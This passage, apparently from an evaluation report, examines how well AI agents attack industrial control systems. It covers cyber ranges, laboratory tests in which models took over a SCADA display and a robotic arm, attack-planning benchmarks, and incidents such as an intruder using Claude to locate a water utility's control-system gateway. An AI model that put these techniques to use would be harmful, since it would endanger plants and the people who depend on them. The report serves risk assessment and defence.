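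### What each pattern would predict for an industrial range

If industrial ranges behave like The Last Ones, agents should get visibly further before any of them finishes, and the first success should be unreliable. Other developers' models should follow within weeks, and the solve rate should climb. The first success on Cooling Tower fits this pattern, but the record since then fits less well, because Mythos 5 failed and no other developer's model is known to have completed the range.

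Under the Zero Energy pattern, a model that fails every attempt at an industrial range could have a successor that completes it every time, and operators would get no warning from the completion rate. It would then be a mistake to be reassured by Mythos 5's failure, or by a long run of failures by any one generation of models.

This pattern may not carry over fully to industrial ranges. The Astra models succeeded by experimenting on computers, where a failed experiment usually wastes only time. An industrial range allows the same approach if the simulated plant tolerates mistakes or resets between tries. If the plant shuts down for good after a wrong move, as a real plant's protective systems are meant to ensure, an agent gets few tries and the table's last column is the better guide. Two industrial ranges with the same network could therefore produce very different first solves if their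 builders handled failure differently.

Running the Astra models on Cooling Tower would help show what held earlier models back. If it was weak IT skills, models that can take over a hardened company network should complete the range in most attempts. If they failed as Mythos 5 did, the obstacle would more likely be the plant itself or getting into it from the company network, and success on company networks would be a weak predictor of danger to industrial sites.

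### Many ranges instead of one

Each pattern comes from a single network, so either could be peculiar to that network's design. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University in China, avoids this problem by using eight simulated company networks with 156 internal computers in total. It also includes 15 real web applications that contain 110 weaknesses. The team released the ranges and the testing software publicly so that others can repeat the measurements.

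The tests cover two stages. In the first, an agent must break into a web application from outside. In the second, it starts from an entry point and must spread through a company's internal network. Some of the networks include decoy machines, protective software or a monitoring operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour, none of which The Last Ones has. A separate program checks each claimed success against evidence from the machines to guard against false reports.

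Liu and colleagues tested six AI systems with the same prompts and budgets. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, did best, with 16.1 per cent of the web tasks and 31.7 per cent of the internal network tasks. The agents often failed to complete long chains of actions, set off the decoys, and gave different results on repeated runs of the same test. The researchers concluded that current systems were not yet reliable attackers from end to end. Yet GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones. The two results are compatible, but someone who knew only that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones would probably have a higher opinion of it.

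The ranges also offer three levels of help. For an internal network, an agent may get only the address of the entry point, the address and a description of the network's layout, or both of these and specific hints about the network's weaknesses. More concrete hints raised GPT-5.5's score on these tasks from 31.7 to 46.3 per cent. Finding a route was therefore part of the model's difficulty, but it still failed more than half the tasks with the hints. Evaluators could use the same method on an industrial range, giving some agents a map of the office network and others a description of the plant's process to see which raises the solve rate more.

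With eight networks, a first solve of one would be one result among many, so a model that happened to suit that network would stand out less. If the ranges are published, however, later models may encounter them in their training data, and a rising score could then partly reflect memory. AISI could keep a set of ranges private, but if each took five months, as Zero Energy did, building eight one after another would take more than three years. Industrial versions would each need a simulated plant as well.

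## Tests with real industrial equipment, and tests of planning and knowledge

An evaluator who doubts that a simulated plant behaves like a real one can test with real controllers in a laboratory. Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting and security company, published tests of this kind on 6 October 2026, in which AI models met every objective the company had set. In the same month Frenos, an industrial security company, published results from far more trials, but its models only had to write plans. Other teams have tested whether a model can adapt an attack to new equipment, repeat a known attack, or interpret the traces that attacks leave behind. In all of these tests, people did part of the work that an agent on Cooling Tower has to do alone, and which part they did matters a good deal.

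### A factory in a laboratory

Booz Allen's testbed in Chantilly, Virginia, simulated a manufacturing plant. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, it contained hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. The company connected them in layered zones like those of a working factory and kept the network isolated. Infocom, a Greek technology outlet, reports that Booz Allen used two frontier models and declined to name them.

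The operators told the models which parts of the network they could work in and gave them general directions, but no source code, engineering documents or guidance on industrial systems. The models had to find and identify the equipment before they could reach it. They met all eight objectives. The fastest recorded progression from first breaching the outer boundary to acting within the plant's control systems took just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it.

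The test of the SCADA platform shows more clearly how the models worked. One model tried to change the control room's screens but altered a version of the display that nobody was using. It noticed that nothing had changed, found the version in use and took over the screens. It also found that one gateway already had trusted connections to 14 industrial devices, including every controller the model had identified. The model concluded that an intruder on the gateway could send commands to the plant while showing the operators false readings. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* (2026), an opinion piece, points out that the model only inferred this possibility and did not deceive a real operator.

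Firewalls, network separation and protective software slowed or blocked some of the models' actions. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often found a way around these defences. They mostly used the devices' ordinary functions, as a skilled engineer could. According to Help Net Security, the main change is speed, because a single run combined work that used to take several specialists days.

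### Human approval and objectives chosen by the tester

The models had to stop for human approval before any physical action. Infocom and Eurasia Review report that the models also needed approval before each attempt to exploit a weakness.

How much this weakens the result depends on how often the humans refused requests. If they approved every one, the models would have done the same things without the rule, only faster. If they refused some, they were filtering out the models' mistakes, and people and models met the eight objectives together. Even a simple approval could have shown a model that it was on the right track. A count of refusals would help distinguish these cases, but the press accounts don't include one.

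An attacker who leaves an agent to run unattended can't check its actions, but one who stays at the keyboard can approve them much as Booz Allen's staff did. The tests are therefore better evidence of how much a model can help a person than of what it can do alone.

Booz Allen also chose the objectives and built the environment. People who know their own laboratory may pick goals they expect to be reachable, even without meaning to. The models met every objective, so none was hard enough to show the limits of their ability.

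The score of eight out of eight also doesn't show how often the model succeeds, because each objective was a different task and may have taken one attempt or many. A model that succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts, as Mythos Preview did on Cooling Tower, would meet all eight objectives about 80 per cent of the time if it had ten attempts at each. The 16-minute time comes from a single run and may not be typical. On Zero Energy, the fastest run took about a third of the median time.

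The result is even weaker evidence about the pace of progress. Nobody outside the company knows when the two models came out, and the accounts include no Booz Allen test of an older model on the same equipment. A model from a year earlier might also have met some or all of the objectives.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises both the Chantilly laboratory and security monitoring for industrial systems. According to Infocom, the company itself calls the findings preliminary. Its commercial interest is no reason to dismiss them, but it makes independent replication more valuable. Replication would be hard while the models are unnamed.

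### Trial and error on a real controller

Mistakes also have different consequences on real equipment. *$536 and 8 Hours* (Paganini, 2026) describes how researchers at Forescout, another security company, had Claude adapt a working attack on one programmable logic controller to a different model of controller. Claude succeeded without the device's source code or a way to watch its program run. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that the work took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in model use, and that the researchers needed considerable expertise to get past dead ends and false leads.

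At a later stage, the AI wrote an attack that accidentally destroyed the controller. In a simulation, the evaluators would have reset the device and started again, but an attacker using real equipment would have to buy another controller. AI may speed up the testing that Assante and Lee expected attackers to do on similar equipment, but attackers still need the equipment.

The accident also shows that an attacker can do damage without understanding much, although a dead controller may only cause a shutdown.

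### Attack plans that work in a simulator

Frenos tested ten AI models, which it did not name, without using a real plant. The targets were industrial systems such as those in water treatment and electricity distribution. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the 16,980 tests consisted of 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 simulated runs. Frenos sells a platform for simulated attacks on industrial networks, according to CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry's First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*, so it too has an interest in the demand for protection against real ones.

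For each plan, Frenos told the model about the target, the access the attacker already had, the actions available and the goal. The model had to arrange the actions into a sequence, and the researchers checked in a simulation whether that sequence would reach the goal. Key4biz's *Come l'AI aiuta a pianificare attacchi cyber a reti elettriche e idriche* gives these details and most of the scores below.

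| Models | Plan attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three best frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Other three frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best open-weight model from outside the US | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The scores of about 90 per cent and those of 17.9 to 31.9 per cent belong to different models, so the lower figures do not come from a stricter marking of the same plans. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) also reports them as the results of three separate models.

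Small differences in accuracy at each step could produce such a wide split between frontier models, because errors compound in a plan as they do on a range. The split need not mean that some models understand industrial attacks and others don't. With seven steps, a model that gets each one right 98.5 per cent of the time produces a valid plan in 90 per cent of attempts, while a model that gets each one right 80 per cent of the time does so in only 21 per cent. Some models may also have refused some requests, which would lower their scores for reasons unrelated to skill.

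Yeni Şafak attributes the gap between commercial and open-weight models to differences in safeguards. That explanation is hard to follow, because weak safeguards should make a model more willing to plan an attack, not worse at it. The best open-weight model beat three of the six frontier models, so the label "frontier" is a poor guide to how well a model plans attacks. Key4biz notes that the study does not establish when an open-weight model will match the best scores.

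Frenos also distinguishes coverage, the share of attack routes for which a model produced a working plan at least once, from consistency, the share of all attempts that worked. A model with a 30 per cent chance of success on each of ten independent tries per route would have a consistency of about 30 per cent but a coverage of about 97 per cent. High coverage is useful to an attacker who can tell which plans work. Frenos used a simulator to do that, but an attacker without one would need expertise or would have to try the plans on the target.

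The sample is large enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the gap between the two groups of frontier models. The published percentages are consistent with 210 attempts for most models and 420 for two, which would total exactly 2,520. The three best models' scores are too close to rank them on 210 attempts each.

The study's weakness is how much information it gave the models. On a cyber range, an agent has to discover the network's layout and the actions available to it, and GPT-5.5 did noticeably better on Liu and colleagues' networks when given that kind of information. Even with everything provided, the models in Frenos's tests sometimes skipped necessary steps or assumed access they did not have. A competent person could correct such errors, but an unattended agent would discover them only when the attack stalled.

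A plan can also reach its goal but set off alarms on the way. *GridStratLLM* (Kellerer and Hagenmeyer, 2026) describes an agent system that coordinates attacks on industrial networks, and evaluates plans from four frontier models with two network monitors, one open-source and one commercial. Such monitors could reject some plans that Frenos's simulator would accept. Kellerer and Hagenmeyer also recorded just over 24 hours of data containing 436 attacks, which others can use to train detection software. They recorded it on a hardware-in-the-loop testbed, where physical devices run as part of a simulation.

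### Carrying out a plan that people supply

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, reversed these roles in its own work, where researchers described an attack and the AI had to carry it out. The purpose was defensive. After an attack, other defenders usually get only a written account, and rebuilding the attack to test their protections can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

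PNNL's system, ALOHA, uses Claude to reconstruct an attack from a person's plain-English description, fixing errors as they come up. It then launches the attack in an isolated environment. After the defenders strengthen their protections, ALOHA attacks again.

The researchers tried this on a model of a water treatment plant, at a facility that PNNL manages for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The attack had more than 100 steps. Reconstructing it took three hours, and PNNL estimates it would otherwise have taken weeks. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* dates the work to the summer of 2025 and identifies the AI model as Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had written tools that made it easier for Claude to act on the network. In one run a tool failed, and Claude found another way to do the same job.

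Neither account gives a success rate. Three hours could be typical, or it could be the time of a run that went well.

Still, with this much help Sonnet 4 reproduced an attack of more than 100 steps on a model water plant most of a year before any AI model completed the seven steps of Cooling Tower. This should not move the date of the first solve back to 2025, because people had already worked out the attack and built some of the means to carry it out. But the date of a first solve depends heavily on how much help the testers allow. If one evaluator gives an agent a description of the attack and another gives it only a foothold, the time between their first solves is weak evidence of how fast models improved.

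### Reading the evidence from a plant

*Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes how the CAI agent did in the Dragos OT CTF, a 48-hour industrial security contest held from 29 to 31 October 2025, before Cooling Tower. CAI solved 32 of the 34 challenges and finished sixth among more than 1,000 teams. The top three teams each solved 33. Researchers at Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that develops CAI, reported the result themselves.

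CAI led between the seventh and eighth hours. Its developers stopped it after 24 hours, when it had as many points as the eventual winner, before deductions for hints. They stress that CAI scored 37 per cent faster than the average of the top five human teams on its way to 10,000 points, but the fastest human team reached that mark only about ten minutes after CAI.

People helped CAI by fetching the challenges, submitting the answers, giving it some guidance and occasionally bringing in other models. They also took every official hint, which reduced the score. The comparison with the human teams is therefore loose, but it is fair to conclude that an AI system with modest help was competitive at these tasks by late 2025.

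The tasks were mostly about interpreting evidence. They covered phishing and initial access, event logs, recorded industrial network traffic, unfamiliar programs and other digital traces, with some questions about industrial hardware. Analysts use these skills to investigate attacks. The same skills could help an attacker, because Stage 1 of Assante and Lee's model consists largely of gathering and interpreting information about a plant.

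Operating a plant differs from analyzing a recording because the plant responds to what the operator does. When a live controller acts on an instruction, the process changes seconds or minutes later, and a protective system may then step in. Wrong guesses don't change a recording, and the solver never has to decide whether to stop a pump, for example. CAI's score is evidence that it could interpret industrial network protocols, but the contest did not test whether it could use that knowledge to control a process.

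### From a plan to an attack

Models often do worse when they have to act than when they only have to plan. An agent in a real network has to find out most of what Frenos supplied, and its actions can fail for reasons the plan didn't cover. Help Net Security reports that in an attack on a Mexican water utility, a model singled out the gateway to the industrial side as a target, but the attacker never got past it.

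Acting also has the advantage of providing feedback. A plan that named the wrong version of the control room's display would fail in a test like Frenos's. In Booz Allen's laboratory, the model made that mistake but corrected it after its action had no effect. A model's score for written plans is therefore not an upper limit on what it could achieve by acting. Key4biz reports that tools which supply more context and feedback might improve the scores, although Frenos did not measure this. How much feedback helps in a real plant depends on the consequences of each failed action. An attacker could not often learn from failures that destroy a controller, as happened to Forescout's.

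Help Net Security considers knowledge of the physical process the scarce ingredient in real attacks, and Booz Allen's test tested it only lightly. According to Infocom, the model that moved the robotic arm first mapped the arm's protection zones and limits of movement, then made a controlled movement. This took some understanding of the machine, but much less than ruining a batch of products unnoticed would take.

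Models may already have some of this engineering knowledge, since they can explain how industrial equipment works to people who have never seen it. None of these tests measured that knowledge separately. An evaluator could measure it by giving an agent full control of a simulated plant from the start and scoring only the agent's effect on the process.

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, examines an attack that causes $100 billion of damage. GovAI estimates that this would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times the disruption of any previous cyberattack on a grid. It found no single narrow technical bottleneck, and the main constraint appears to be operational capacity. If so, a model that writes perfect plans for one substation, or takes over one factory, would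 remove only part of the obstacle to an attack on that scale. A smaller attack, such as one on a single waterworks, would presumably need much less of that capacity.

A solve rate for a physical plant would require real equipment, an agent working alone and a known number of repeated attempts, and none of the five tests below has all three.

| Test | Equipment | Human role | Defenders | What counted as success | Repeat attempts |
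|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booz Allen, 2026 | Real controllers, SCADA platform and robotic arm | Gave general directions and approved risky actions | Firewalls and protective software; no responding staff described | Meeting each of eight objectives that the company chose | No count reported |
| Forescout, 2026 | Real controllers | Steered the model past dead ends | None described | Making an existing attack work on a different controller | No count reported |
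| Frenos, 2026 | Simulator | Supplied the target data, access, possible actions and goal | None described | A plan that reaches its goal in simulation | Yes: 2,520 plans across ten models |
| PNNL, 2025 | Model of a water treatment plant | Described the attack and built tools for the model | Strengthened protections between attacks | Rebuilding the described attack | More than one run, but no success rate |
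| CAI in the Dragos contest, 2025 | Mostly recorded data and program files | Fetched challenges, submitted answers and gave hints | None | A correct answer to each challenge | One contest |

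## Attacks on real industrial sites

The timing of attacks on real plants does not clearly show that the first solve of Cooling Tower in May 2026 marked a practical change. Reports of serious attacks increased during the year, but the increase began before May, and a war could also explain it. The best-documented case of an AI model helping an intruder look for a plant's control systems came even earlier.

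### An intruder at a Mexican water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of official data and civilian records. The intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the technical work. One victim was a municipal water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes the intrusion at the utility. Dragos, an industrial security company, was helping Gambit Security, which had recovered a large collection of the intruder's materials.

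The intruder got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server that links the business computers to the industrial systems. Without being given any background on industrial equipment, it identified the server's purpose and its value as a target, then looked for a way in. Its attempts to log in failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder ever reached the control systems. According to Help Net Security, the intruder had been looking for data to steal and took an interest in the industrial systems only after learning of the connection.

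Dragos reports that Claude identified the server within hours of getting access to the office network. Dragos thinks a person would usually have needed considerably longer. It concluded that current models add no new industrial attack skills but make it easier for an intruder already in the office network to notice the plant. Dragos had not seen AI compromise and disrupt infrastructure on its own in any real investigation.

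The intrusion stopped in the office network, as the first attempts on Cooling Tower did. But unlike the range, the utility may have had no workable path to its control systems, so a stronger model might also have failed to log in.

The campaign ended before Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview. AISI dates Claude Opus 4.5 to November 2025 and Opus 4.6 to February 2026, so the intruder presumably used one of these or an older model. Even Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, the easier range. A model could therefore help a person who was directing it before it could complete that range, which makes a first solve a late sign of this kind of usefulness.

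### Scripts aimed at industrial controllers

The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) and other agencies warned on 19 August that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers in the United States. The targets included factories, energy and water systems, chemical plants and food producers. According to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, the activity was mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destruction. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agencies thought the attackers were preparing for later attacks and saw the use of AI as an evolution in the attackers' capabilities.

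In Assante and Lee's model, this development work is the start of Stage 2. The attackers may even have experimented on live plants, since the NSA says the work was directed at controllers in the United States.

The warning's timing, three months after the first solve, is weak evidence that the two are connected. Writing a script is a much smaller task than completing a range, and earlier models could do it. ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים*, an Israeli news article, reports that in October 2024 OpenAI banned accounts that Iranian hackers had used to study industrial equipment and develop attack code. The NSA's announcement does not identify the model used to write the newer scripts.

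The agencies asked operators to install security updates, keep controllers off the internet where possible, restrict access and watch for unusual activity. This was standard advice before AI agents existed. Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI makes this work more urgent but the main lesson is still to remove attackers' paths to critical systems.

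### What attackers know about the machinery

Intruders who reach industrial equipment often do little with it. The Russian security company Kaspersky reviews published research on attacks on industry every quarter. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) describes many attempts on control systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security counts roughly forty incidents in the review, most of them ordinary espionage and extortion, and says only a handful reached the machinery.

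The most damaging attack was at an Israeli food producer. The intruder knew enough about industrial refrigeration to destroy the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Malicious software meant for Israeli water treatment and desalination plants did no damage, because a programming error made it delete itself first. Its developers also had not finished the part that was supposed to affect the water.

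Help Net Security concludes that an attacker's knowledge of the process determines whether an attack causes real damage or only a nuisance. That is plausible, but a handful of cases can't establish it. Investigators also partly infer what an attacker knew from the damage, so an attacker who got lucky would look like an expert. Damage can happen by accident, as it did when Forescout's researchers destroyed a controller. The knowledge required also depends on the target, since spoiling food by warming a freezer takes far less expertise than damaging a steam turbine.

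Kaspersky's researchers expect AI tools to make up for attackers' missing knowledge soon. Help Net Security argues that this had already begun at the Mexican utility. That seems overstated, because Claude worked out where the route to the plant might be, which is different from knowing how to harm the plant once inside.

Researchers at the Israeli security company Claroty used AI to reproduce about half a year of research on industrial refrigeration in 28 minutes, according to ynet. However, people repeating known research have a good idea of what to ask and can recognise a correct answer. An attacker with no background in refrigeration would have neither advantage, so AI could save them much less time.

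### Physical disruption after May

On 11 and 12 October 2026, someone tampered with refrigeration systems at more than 700 shops in France. The attack caused fires and ruined food, with losses in the tens of millions of euros, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026). France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026) reports that Iran denied any role. It also reports similar attacks in November on supermarkets in ten other European countries, for which nobody had yet been blamed.

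Attackers also targeted more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July. Gulf News' *From FBI chief to US jails* reports that Iran was the suspect. The FBI investigated attacks on water and wastewater systems in at least seven states, and some systems lost pressure or had flooded facilities, according to HeadTopics' *نقش هوش مصنوعی در حملات سایبری ایران به زیرساختهای جهانی*, a Persian summary of press reports.

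Nobody has publicly shown that AI made any of these attacks possible. The closest evidence comes from Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, which found that a group that probably belongs to Shahid Kaveh has moved from using personal chatbot accounts to running AI tools in its own attack infrastructure. But IntelFusions notes that Recorded Future has not independently connected that infrastructure to the French attack. In December, *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) also reported evidence that Iranian hackers use AI for attacks on infrastructure. At about the same time, ynet wrote that it was still unclear how far AI was involved in carrying out those attacks.

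A simpler explanation for the timing is the war that the United States and Israel have been fighting with Iran since February 2026. By April, three months before the Minnesota attacks, US agencies were warning that attacks on infrastructure had escalated and that some had caused disruption and financial loss, according to the World Economic Forum (2026). Shahid Kaveh had broken into industrial devices in several US states in 2023 and 2024, leaving political messages but causing little disruption. It may have gained skill since then, or simply become more willing to do damage. ynet quotes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, as seeing a change in both skill and willingness.

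The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026) reports that the attackers have moved from one manufacturer's equipment to several. This change is also hard to interpret, because either AI or a larger staff could have helped. Forescout, for example, used AI to adapt an attack to a different controller.

Many of these attacks were also easier than Cooling Tower in that the attacker didn't have to cross an office network, which is where the early models got stuck on the range. The agencies' warnings in April concerned industrial devices that anyone could reach from the internet, and the French shops' controllers were exposed too, so an attacker could connect straight to them. People could evidently do serious damage at such sites without a model that can complete Cooling Tower. The range is more relevant to better-protected plants,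 and the attacks of 2026 are a poor guide to how those plants would fare.

### Why incident counts are a weak test

An attack can take a long time to become public. The dates below come from Dragos, Help Net Security and a second review of the same quarter, Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026).

| Event | When it happened | When details became public |
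|---|---|---|
| Failed attack on a Swedish thermal power plant | Spring 2025 | April 2026 |
| Intrusions at waterworks in five Polish towns | During 2025 | May 2026 |
| AI-assisted campaign in Mexico | December 2025 to February 2026 | April 2026 |
| Software built to corrupt engineering simulations | 2005 | Second quarter of 2026 |

Counting attacks by disclosure date would place all four in the quarter of the first solve, but they all happened earlier.

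An attack on an industrial site can be mistaken for an accident. On 29 December 2025, a turbine stopped at a Polish plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. Maintenance was under way, so the company assumed that a contractor had made a mistake. Poland's national response team treated the stoppage as a possible attack only because it knew of similar events. Its investigation took more than three months, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, partly because important records were missing, including some that operators had erased while restoring the plant. A well-publicised wave of attacks can by itself raise the number of attacks recorded, because people become more likely to investigate unexplained failures.

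The total depends on what counts as one incident. Kaspersky's second review lists 163 incidents for the quarter, against roughly forty in the first, because the second lists incidents that victims confirmed publicly. The attack on the French shops could be counted as one incident or more than 700.

Even a perfect count of attacks would vary by chance. Suppose that five attacks with physical effects happen in an average quarter, independently of one another. Chance alone would produce ten or more in about 3 per cent of quarters, so ten would be a reasonable alarm level. But if the true rate doubled to ten, only 54 per cent of quarters would reach that level. Real attacks come in campaigns, which makes the counts vary even more.

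Finding out who was responsible for an attack is harder, and finding out whether they used AI is harder still. US officials suspected Iran of tampering with fuel tank readings at American petrol stations, but people briefed on the investigation told CNN that the government might never be certain because the hackers had left so little evidence. Investigators know AI's role in the Mexican campaign because Gambit recovered the attacker's own materials, and Dragos could examine more than 350 items from them. Investigators with only the victim's damaged equipment would often be unable to tell whether a person or a model had written the instructions. The label "not attributed to AI" therefore includes attacks in which nobody could tell whether AI was used, as well as those carried out without it.

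The absence of AI-run attacks on plants would also be weak evidence about what the best models can do. Access to Mythos Preview was still restricted in May, and the public versions of other leading models have safeguards. Most organisations with access do not want to attack a waterworks. A government that does may prefer to keep its access secret until it needs it.

A better measure might be the time between an intruder entering the office network and first trying to attack the plant, because it depends less on how many people want to attack. Investigators would need many cases and a baseline without AI, though, since speed alone does not prove that a model was involved. At the Polish plant, the attacker was exploring the network by 18 December and caused the shutdown eleven days later, and CERT Polska does not attribute any of this to AI in its account.

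### How soon others can use the capability

A result from a restricted model matters to most plant operators only when attackers can get a model that is as capable. Open-weight models are the clearest way for attackers to get one, since developers can't monitor who uses these models or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models on cyber tasks. It measured the lag by comparing each model's release date with that of an older closed model with a similar score. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on individual security tasks, and like Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on cyber ranges. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

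The shorter lag is how quickly these models caught up with what came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so AISI would not extend it to those two later jumps. AISI also considered its range results weaker evidence than the results from the separate tasks, because it had fewer ranges.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave an early indication of the lag. UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. Moonshot released the model on 16 July, a little over three months after Anthropic's partners got access to Mythos Preview, and TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights. The lag to a first completion was therefore shorter than AISI had estimated. But Kimi K3 averaged only 17 of the 32 steps, about the same as Opus 4.6, which was about five months older. The most capable US models averaged 28.5.

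The difference was larger on a test in which models had to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The strongest models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 still did better than GLM-5.2 overall, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model had solved one. Kimi K3 solved none of the tasks that involve finding unknown weaknesses in real products. Irregular thinks the remaining gap is due less to a lack of security knowledge than to difficulty working reliably for a long time.

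Newer estimates disagree about how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports a closer result from the testing company Vals, which used two simulated company networks. An open DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the tasks on average, and OpenAI's restricted security model completed 81 per cent. That difference of eight percentage points can't be converted into months without knowing how quickly scores on those tests rise. Open-weight models scored much lower on Frenos's planning test, which suggests that the gap may be wider for industrial attacks.

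Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length range attempt costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Opus models. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 50 per cent. Repeated attempts would help less on a defended network, or if the model got stuck at the same step every time.

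People already appear to be running such systems on a large scale. According to IntelFusions, Recorded Future counted nearly 3,000 servers with an open-source AI agent that carries out break-ins largely on its own, twice as many as a month earlier. The count reflects interest in the software, but some of the servers may belong to defenders who are testing it, and the count does not measure how many break-ins succeeded. An attacker who uses an open-weight model avoids the developer's safeguards and monitoring, but still has to get into the network and avoid or outpace its defenders, which are the other obstacles that AISI lists, as quoted by Mathur.

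If AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of similar ability would have appeared between August and November 2026. Nobody has published a separate Cooling Tower result for an open-weight model, so it is unknown whether one with similar ability at industrial attacks did appear. Ten attempts each with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would be a good start, and would cost less than $1,000 in total at prices like GLM-5.2's.

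## Statistical reasoning: how much one first solve can tell

One valid completion proves that a model can complete a range, but ten failed attempts would not prove that it can't. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of how often a model would succeed. AISI reported the Cooling Tower result as 3 of 10 attempts, without a margin of error. The intervals, probabilities and significance tests below are new calculations from published counts, not AISI's figures.

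### What ten attempts can show

If a model has a true solve rate of p and its attempts are independent, it fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n and completes the range at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a solve rate of 10 per cent and ten attempts, the chance of no completions is 0.9^10, or 35 per cent, and the chance of at least one is 65 per cent. If two evaluators each gave this model ten attempts, there would be a 45 per cent chance that only one of them saw a completion.

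One can also work backwards from a count to the true rates that could plausibly have produced it. For 3 completions in 10 attempts, the lower end of an exact 95 per cent interval is the rate at which a model would get three or more completions only 2.5 per cent of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would get three or fewer equally rarely.

| Result | Completions | Exact 95% interval for the true solve rate |
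|---|---|---|
| Newer Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Kimi K3 on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Any model that fails ten times | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The newer Mythos Preview's true success rate on Cooling Tower could therefore be anywhere from one in fifteen to nearly two in three. A model that failed all ten attempts could have a true rate of 30 per cent, the rate observed for the model that made the first solve. A model that succeeded in all twelve attempts could still have a true failure rate of one in four.

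Ruling out a low solve rate takes far more attempts than anyone makes on a range. A model would have to fail 367 times in a row to bring the upper end of the interval down to 1 per cent. At the rough $425 estimated earlier for a full-length attempt with Mythos Preview, that would cost about $156,000. So "no model has solved this range" usually means that no model has solved it in a few attempts.

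McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, count a task as "unlocked" only when a model solves it in at least two of five separate runs, which guards against lucky one-offs. The three completions of Cooling Tower would meet a two-success rule, but Kimi K3's single completion of The Last Ones would not. However, a model with a true solve rate of 30 per cent would get at least two successes only 47 per cent of the time in five attempts, and 85 per cent of the time in ten, so requiring two successes in few attempts would often date the ability too late.

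These intervals account only for chance variation between runs on the same range. The same model might have failed every attempt on a different industrial range of similar difficulty, or succeeded every time. More attempts on Cooling Tower would narrow its interval but would not reduce the uncertainty about other ranges.

### Whether the two checkpoints differed

An earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower and a newer one completed it, which looks like progress. AISI did not report in its May post how many attempts the earlier checkpoint had, but ten is a reasonable guess because that checkpoint had ten on The Last Ones.

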